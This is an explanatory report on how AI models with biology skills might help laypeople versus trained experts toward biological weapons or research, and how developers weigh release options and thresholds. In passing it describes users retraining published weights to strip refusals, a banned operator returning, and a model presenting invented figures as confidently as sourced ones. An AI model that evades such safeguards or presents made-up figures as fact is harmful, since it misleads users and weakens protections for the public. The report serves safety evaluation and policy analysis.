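# Releasing AI models that help trained biologists more than laypeople: how the risks and benefits are weighed

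## What is being decided when an AI model with biology skills is released?

Some AI models can now summarise biology research, suggest experiments and help scientists find out why an experiment failed. This can speed the search for new medicines, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon. Before each release, the company that built the model therefore decides who may use it and for what work. Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

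In May 2026 someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The scientists wanted to study changes that affect how a virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines, or to a more dangerous virus. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the request was blocked by a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for restricted categories. The application read like civilian science, but Anthropic's investigators became more worried when they saw that the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. Without the institute's name, the same text could have come from a vaccine group or a weapons programme, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists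 meant any harm.

Biologists call this kind of knowledge dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm, often through the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Asking users about their purpose is not enough, because some would lie and others would not know what their work was for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

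### Uplift, marginal risk and the level a user reaches

Researchers measure a model's help as uplift, which is how much better a person or team performs with the model than without it. A typical trial randomly assigns participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model, then compares the results. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains that this comparison matters because earlier tests had shown that models could produce dangerous information, but not that they made it easier to get than a search engine did.

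Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it, for models that anyone can download, as the amount by which they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. The idea extends to any release, where marginal risk is the risk added beyond what people could already do with the internet, other models and existing tools. A model can give its users high uplift and still add little risk if a rival's equally capable model is already public.

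Uplift is also ambiguous throughout this subject, because it can be measured by how many times a model multiplies a person's chance of success or by the chance that person ends up with. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A layperson, someone without laboratory training in the field, has a 20% chance of completing each step alone and a 50% chance with a model. The layperson's chance of finishing the project rises nearly ten thousandfold, from about one in ten million to about one in a thousand. An expert, someone with doctoral-level or equivalent practical training, goes from 80% to 90% on each step, so the expert's chance of finishing only about triples, from 11% to 35%. The layperson's chance grows by a far larger ratio, but the expert is the one who might well finish the project.

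The right measure depends on the question. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worrying if very many people try, and there are far more laypeople than experts. But failing one essential step is enough to prevent someone from making a working weapon, so some evaluators look at the level of performance people reach. OpenAI gave participants who missed a basic step no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, and counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the threshold it had chosen as a sign of concern.

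### Three kinds of user

Laypeople are the most numerous users and start with the least knowledge, but the term is used loosely. OpenAI's less experienced group had taken at least one university course in biology and was better educated than the company had planned. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. Someone with that degree may or may not have worked in a laboratory.

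A trained person, such as a biologist with a doctorate, already has practical skills and often somewhere to use them, but may lack time or knowledge of a neighbouring field. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, expert reviewers said the model multiplies the speed and breadth of expert research.

Well-resourced teams also have staff, equipment and money. They include state programmes. US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a team can hire competent biologists but may struggle to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists in a narrow field. A second Anthropic threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could take that specialist's place in developing novel weapons.

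Analysts disagree about which of these users should worry us most. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees the most immediate danger in AI lowering barriers for inexperienced people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts also saw the main threat in less-skilled actors and states. By contrast, the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved working scientists, several with state support. These cases are weak evidence about how common each kind of user is, because the company picked them as its most notable.

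Trained biologists are also the people most able to turn a model's help into treatments. Blocking advanced biology for everyone takes little away from laypeople, who mostly want health advice and education, but it removes much of the help that could benefit medicine.

### From a written answer to a working result

Making an experiment work takes more than correct instructions. Second Thoughts' essay *Tacit Knowledge* points out that researchers published protocols for most of the relevant techniques long ago, yet biologists with years of lab experience still describe an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out. Much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, together with the parts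 of a procedure that nobody wrote down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is the subject of Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, criticises the view that a weapon-maker needs only materials, scientific knowledge and equipment.

Developers have tried to test for tacit knowledge with written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of unpublished multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. These scores are evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of hands-on skill, because any fact that fits into a multiple-choice answer can be written down.

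Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how researchers produce viruses, and they argue that language models can put into words much of what such projects need. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes overcome the barrier, but not how often, and keeping living material alive takes different skills from chemistry. A small laboratory pilot by Anthropic in 2024 gives their view a little more support. Participants with a model did no better than those with only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggests that the missing skill may matter less than many people suppose. The pilot is very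 weak evidence, though, because it had only eight participants and used fairly basic procedures.

Obtaining materials is another obstacle, but it is shrinking. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, and suppliers now sell standard kits and equipment that laboratories once had to improvise.

Judgement may be the obstacle that most separates laypeople from experts. In the tests for Anthropic's June 2026 system card, chemists found that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, and that they could tell which only by working the figures out again. Biologists found its procedures superficial until an expert refined them. Anthropic concluded that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise. Developers also face difficulty in judging a model's output, since Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the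 biological designs from its trials would work.

### General language models and biological models

The debate involves two kinds of AI model. General language models such as Claude or ChatGPT learn mainly from text, and anyone who can type a question can use them. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A biological model can predict what a molecule will do or propose a new one, but its user needs to know what to ask for and how to make the result. The benefits can be large. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a model that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells that revealed a possible route to treatment. The risks also differ from those of a chatbot. According to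 Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used a biological model to design a synthetic virus unlike any seen in nature.

A risk assessment of one family therefore does not fully apply to the other. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* notes that even assessments of language models alone have ranged from serious alarm to the conclusion that they are roughly equivalent to an internet search, and that AI may lower the barriers at some stages of weapons development more than at others.

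The distinction between language models and specialised biological tools is also fading. Language models can now operate these tools, and sometimes they can do without them. Anthropic asked several Claude models to predict which altered versions of a virus's protein shell would assemble correctly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Using reasoning alone, recent Claude models did better than a simple use of ESM-2, a model built specifically for proteins.

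### The release options

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer releasing a model chooses who gets access, to what and for which purposes, and can change those terms over time. Public debate often treats release as a choice between open and closed. For a model with biology skills, five options cover most of the range.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can change later |
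|---|---|---|
| No release | Staff and invited testers | Everything, including the decision itself |
| Vetted users only (trusted access) | People or organisations that pass a check | It can widen, narrow or end access |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone, with some topics blocked | It can tighten or loosen the blocks, ban accounts or withdraw the model |
| Public access without special safeguards | Anyone | It can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but cannot take back help already given |
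| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Very little, because existing copies stay in use |

A company can choose more than one option for a single model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers detect restricted biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and loosened the block two months later. It estimated that holding the whole model back would have delayed access for users in every other field by weeks or months.

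Developers lose this flexibility when they publish a model's weights. They cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or, by default, see what anyone does with them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. But publishing the weights also lets scientists inspect the model closely and run it on confidential data without sending the data to anyone.

Even the reversible options are harder to undo than the table suggests. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the grant application, the operator of the platform that had carried the request returned within days. If a closed model were stolen, the result would be close to having published it. Anthropic judged that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology skills.

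### From mild uplift to help for experts, 2024 to 2026

The first large trials found little cause for concern. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students completed five written tasks about making a biological threat. Half of each group had access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and neither difference was statistically significant. Each arm had only 25 people, so the trial could have detected only very large effects. The experts, unlike the students, used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 can't be attributed to expertise alone.

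The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, went further the same month and concluded that language models did not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their results, since RAND had tested only the planning of an attack and OpenAI had tested only information gathering.

By the spring of 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 and its sister model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. In May 2025 Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). These included classifiers that check conversations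 as they happen and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. The protections targeted long, connected help with a weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company could no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below a danger threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept its ordinary safeguards because the company had determined that it did not need stricter ones, but the company had made no such determination for Opus 4. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests were reassuring, which made the decision easier to take.

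Anthropic designed the Opus 4 protections with beginners in mind. It later judged that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could not say the same of its 2026 models. Beginners continued to benefit too, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models often raised novices to expert level on computer-based work. But in its June 2026 system card, Anthropic also expected significant help for biologists, "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts. It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve its chances, but would still fall short of replacing most world-class specialists. It said this last judgement was much less clear than for any earlier model. Anthropic reached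 the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and again gave only vetted users direct access.

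## Do trained experts gain more from these models than laypeople do?

The most direct test would be to give laypeople and experts the same laboratory task, let half of each group use a current model, and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Researchers have tested laypeople in the laboratory and at the computer, but they have tested experts almost entirely on written plans, with different tasks and scoring. In 2024, OpenAI gave students and biologists with doctorates the same tasks, but it used GPT-4, and RAND's study from the same month used models of a similar age. Claims that experts gain more from today's models therefore depend on comparing studies that differ in much more than their participants.

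The comparison is still useful because some patterns recur. Laypeople do much better on written questions when they have a model, but only slightly better, if at all, in laboratory work. Experts with a model write much better plans than experts without one. Whether experts gain more than laypeople depends partly on how we measure the gain.

### Laypeople in the laboratory

The best evidence about laypeople comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from a biological science, so "layperson" here means someone who is new to laboratory work but may know some biology.

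The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received no laboratory training except in safety, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models beforehand, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

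Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work, and the researchers declared in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

Another often-quoted number from this trial, a 1.42-fold improvement, is a statistical model's prediction of how much access to AI would improve the success rate on a typical task of this sort. The researchers fitted the model afterwards, pooling the results of all five tasks, because so few people finished. The 95% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is sound) runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to AI may have lowered people's success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and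 a half. The researchers put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, their estimate was slightly lower, at 1.32, and just as uncertain.

How far people got is better evidence of a modest benefit. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. On the task of growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had tested only one task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the overall results as a positive trend without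 statistical significance, which seems fair.

The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers had assumed that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were near 6%. Outside forecasts were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, whose forecasts came to 12% without models and 27% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore gives some confidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what laypeople could do in the lab, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect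 that would still matter.

In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees without laboratory experience spent three days on a routine procedure. Some had only the internet, and others also had an OpenAI model. The group with the model tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a significant result was very unlikely with so few participants.

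In the larger trial, Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who knew more biology gained more from the models, and found no sign that they did. This is weak evidence about experts, because the researchers could run the check on only one task and all the participants had little experience in biology.

### What held the laypeople back

Some commentators took the trial as confirmation that laypeople can't succeed without tacit knowledge, whatever a model tells them. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. Better models would help only slowly if people failed because they lacked manual skill and a trained eye, but the next generation could change the result if the problem was bad advice.

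Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a good deal of bad advice. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a step that required no laboratory work, picking the right materials from a list. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 60 people who reached this step with choosing correctly. Only 12 of them later succeeded at the task, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle.

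The notebooks showed that many people had ordered several materials, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This puts the success rate for the hands-on part at 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies.

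This figure is probably too favorable, because the 29 people who chose correctly were not a random sample and may have been more careful or better informed. Some of the other 31 would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 avoid several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect a future trial to find more uplift. That expectation is reasonable, but it is based on retesting the models, and the 2025 trial gives reason not to assume that better answers lead to better laboratory work.

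In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that people use "tacit knowledge" for hands-on skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easiest of these skills, so it is a mistake to count on inexperience as a safeguard.

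The laboratory trial supports part of this. After eight weeks without a teacher, more than half of each group could grow cells to the required standard, which surprised the organisers because people usually learn this from a mentor. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory and some tasks were simpler than they would be in practice. People can pick up single skills quickly but find it much harder to combine them, and Jia and colleagues themselves regard the need for expert judgement as a real barrier.

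The reanalysis also suggests why training might matter so much. A biologist who had done similar work would have had a good chance of noticing that a model had recommended the wrong materials, while a beginner had no way to tell and could spend weeks on a plan that could not work.

### Laypeople at a computer

The results for laypeople look completely different on tasks that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 people and eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without models. The models dated from the first half of 2025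 and were largely the same ones the laboratory participants used.

The headline result is that laypeople with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They got about 5% of the answers right without models and a little over 17% with them. That is about three and a half times as many right answers, so the figure of 4.16 seems to be a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 17% is odds of about 1 to 5, which is nearly four times as high. Either way the gain is large, but laypeople with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

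Laypeople with a model scored low but still beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks where the researchers had expert results, partly because experts score low on these tests too. Many questions require people to mark every correct statement in a list, so one slip loses the whole question. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and worked without AI, while the laypeople had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study therefore shows that a layperson with a model and plenty of time can outscore an expert who has neither. It does not compare the two groups when both have a model, which is the comparison needed to decide who gains more.

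The study also found that the models working alone often did better than the laypeople using them. In those cases the laypeople made the result worse by asking the wrong thing, or by rejecting good advice and keeping bad. Laypeople therefore probably can't get the full benefit of a model, which is a reason to expect users who can judge its answers to gain more.

### Experts writing plans

Anthropic has run the main recent trials with experts. In 2025 it asked biologists with doctorates to write a detailed plan for a demanding virology task. Those who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet.

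Anthropic ran a trial of the same kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, and published the results in the model's system card. Biologists with the model earned 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for biologists with only the internet. Plans written with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 11.6 for plans written without it. Nobody produced a complete plan that would have worked.

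These differences are large for people who were already well trained, and larger than any the laboratory trial found for beginners. But they are differences between written plans, and a plan with four critical failures may be no more useful in practice than one with eleven. It might still be much easier to fix, if its owner can find the four. The trials were also small, and Anthropic designed and reported them itself.

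Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with ten chemists who had doctorates but were not specialists in chemical weapons. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores, and a comparison group of three is too small for a precise estimate. Comparing the chemists' views with those of specialists who tested the same model is more informative. The chemists mostly rated the model's help as moderate, while the specialists rated it at or near the level of a fellow specialist. People with more relevant expertise therefore reported getting more out of the model, which matches Anthropic's own conclusion.

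Ratings like these depend heavily on who gives them, though. Three chemistry experts assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it the top rating, which Anthropic reserves for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer.

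The Mythos 5.1 tests also include a nearly direct comparison between levels of training. Anthropic gave a group of its own research fellows, who have scientific backgrounds but less relevant training, the same model and much the same instructions as the experts. The experts produced scenarios that they judged largely feasible, while the fellows' plans came out as only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the practical details. The fellows said they had to rely on what they already knew about the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers. Nobody did the exercise without the model, so we can't tell how much of their lead the experts would have had anyway.

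### The crop-protection exercise

For its system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic asked six teams to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and a person skilled in using language models, and had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the specialists were world-leading experts on closely related questions. Independent experts graded the plans.

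Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, and 72.5 on average, while the teams had spent the equivalent of two working days. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge, and considered this its strongest single sign that a model might replace scarce expertise.

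With only six teams, however, the result is weak evidence that generalists with a model do better than specialists with one. If all six teams had been equally good and only luck had decided their order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result does fit well with the more modest idea that the gap between generalists and specialists had become small.

The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so we do not know how far behind the generalists would have been without it, or whether the specialists would have written better plans on their own. The figure of 40 to 95 days is the graders' estimate, not a measurement, and nobody grew a crop to test whether the strategies worked.

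Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams came out slightly ahead of the three generalist teams. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. According to Anthropic, the specialists did better because they noticed technical details that the model had left out, such as a trade-off between different parts of the strategy. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model.

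The two rounds suggest that generalist biologists with a model can come close to specialists with the same model, at least in writing a plan. Specialists would probably have had a clear lead without AI, and if so, the generalists gained more from the model. The benefit may therefore not simply increase with expertise. Among people with doctorates, those who lacked the specific knowledge may have benefited most, because the model could supply it and they could understand and check it.

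In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR pointed out that most of Anthropic's conclusion depended on exercises with human participants, which had the fewest data points. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version of the model, so even the Mythos 5.1 results lag behind the models that people can now use.

### Why test scores, plans and laboratory results differ

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

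The participants in the 2025 laboratory trial could use o3 and its strongest rivals. If test scores carried over to the laboratory, these participants should have done far better than people with only a search engine, but they didn't. Several plausible explanations probably all contribute.

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions, in precise technical language and with the relevant facts included. A beginner whose experiment has failed does not know which facts are relevant. They might type only that the cells look wrong, and may not know what to ask next. Because the test measures what a model can do with an expert's question, it is a better guide to how the model will help experts than beginners.

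Users also have to recognise the model's errors, because in a laboratory, unlike in a test, someone acts on them. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while those who didn't know how carried them into the rest of the plan. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, so two users could end up with very different plans even if its first answers to both were equally flawed.

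Tacit knowledge probably plays a part too. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Seeing someone handle cells correctly may help more than reading a good description of it. The models could examine photographs, but 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded one. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

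Real laboratory data are also messier than test data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. In November 2026 the company introduced 100 tasks built from raw experimental data to test how well AI agents handle such material. Scores on these tasks should reflect real work more closely, although interpreting an experiment is still easier to automate than carrying one out.

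Plans on paper fall in between. They require people to connect many steps, which a single question does not, but only human readers judge them, and those readers can miss a fatal flaw or reject an unusual idea that would have worked. Anthropic has decided to retire one of its automated design tests because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. The company also gives less weight to impressive test results in general, because it has seen models do worse in real software engineering work than on neatly defined tasks, and it believes the same is true of biology.

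Most of these gaps reduce the help that a beginner gets. A beginner may phrase a question badly, miss an error, or not think to upload a photograph. An expert avoids some of these problems and notices others early. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why their results differ from reports of AI systems working successfully with trained researchers. Their explanation is plausible, but their trial could not test it because it had no experts.

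### The missing trial

A laboratory study comparing trained biologists working with and without a model would settle much of this question. A literature search in May 2026 found no such study, and none appears to have been published since.

The closest evidence comes from a series of demonstrations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that uses language models to plan gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers who followed its plans carried out successful experiments. They had some training, and their laboratory work went better than that of most beginners in the 2025 trial. But the demonstration does not show how they would have done with a textbook and a helpful colleague instead. Gene editing is also a different task from those in the trial, so the two success rates are not comparable.

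Without such a trial, there is little controlled laboratory evidence that a model would speed up medical research or a weapons programme. A company that wants to show the benefit and someone who worries about the risk both have to infer from better plans that experiments would also go better. The results for laypeople show that much of the improvement in plans can be lost in the laboratory. Experts would probably lose less, for the reasons above, but nobody has measured how much less.

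### Who gains more?

The studies that had an internet-only group allow a rough comparison.

| Participants | Task | Internet only | With a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | Hong and colleagues |
| Laypeople | Growing cells | 55% succeeded | 69% succeeded | Hong and colleagues |
| Laypeople | Written and computing tasks | About 5% correct | About 17% correct | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
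| Biologists with doctorates | Written plan for a virology task | 37% of points | 64% of points | Anthropic |

In the two written results, the laypeople gained more by ratio and the biologists gained more in percentage points. The laypeople's score rose by a factor of about 3.5, or 12 points, and the biologists' score rose by a factor of about 1.7, or 27 points. Neither ranking is secure, because the tasks, scoring and models all differed, and the biologists had the newer model. The general claim that experts gain more uplift therefore goes beyond the evidence.

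The case that experts reach a higher level than laypeople with these models is stronger than the case that they gain more. Experts start higher and improve substantially, and when Anthropic gave experts and its own fellows the same model and much the same instructions, the experts produced more feasible plans. Even so, none of the experts' plans in the Mythos Preview trial was complete enough to work.

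The evidence also supports the idea that a model's help depends on the user's skill, but that skill seems to be fairly general. In the crop-protection exercise, a doctorate in another branch of biology and a partner who was good with language models were enough to come close to the world's leading specialists. The beginners in the laboratory trial had neither. The important skill may therefore be the ability to check a model's work, which both specialists and generalist biologists have. If that is right, the main effect of models like Mythos 5 is to widen the group of people who can plan specialist work from a handful of leading experts in each field to the far larger number of biologists with a doctorate.

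## How do developers' thresholds treat help to experts?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy built on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or no release. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns people with basic training who want to make a known weapon, and the higher one concerns the development of new weapons. A model that makes trained biologists much faster without giving them new abilities can fall between the two.

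### How a threshold works

A threshold begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might use a model to do harm and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only scenarios that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something the same people could not have caused on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI then sets the threshold at the capabilities that would make the scenario meaningfully more likely.

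Developers cannot ethically test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would be a warning sign, then runs automated tests on each new leading model. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

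OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the scores with all the other evidence, and may ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials, before it judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the model has, the group also examines how well the planned safeguards work. It can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee oversees.

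Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, relies more on argument. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, every three to six months, its specialists write a Risk Report that sets out the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and any release plans that depend on it.

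This rule is looser than the one Anthropic followed in 2025, which required stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule the danger out. Anthropic now has to explain whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and how large the overall risk is. Uncertainty still counts in that assessment, but it no longer triggers a fixed set of safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, designed to be triggered when a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is and plan a response. If a model does reach the critical level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

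### The thresholds for biology

The table gives the main biological thresholds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google's also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The description of Google's levels is based on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

| Threshold | Whose ability it measures | What counts as crossing | What follows |
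|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | The model significantly helps them make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Safety classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continuous testing and security against theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | The model can stand in for that specialist from the design of a novel weapon to its use | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers |
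| OpenAI High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The model gives them meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Strong safeguards before release, and strong security |
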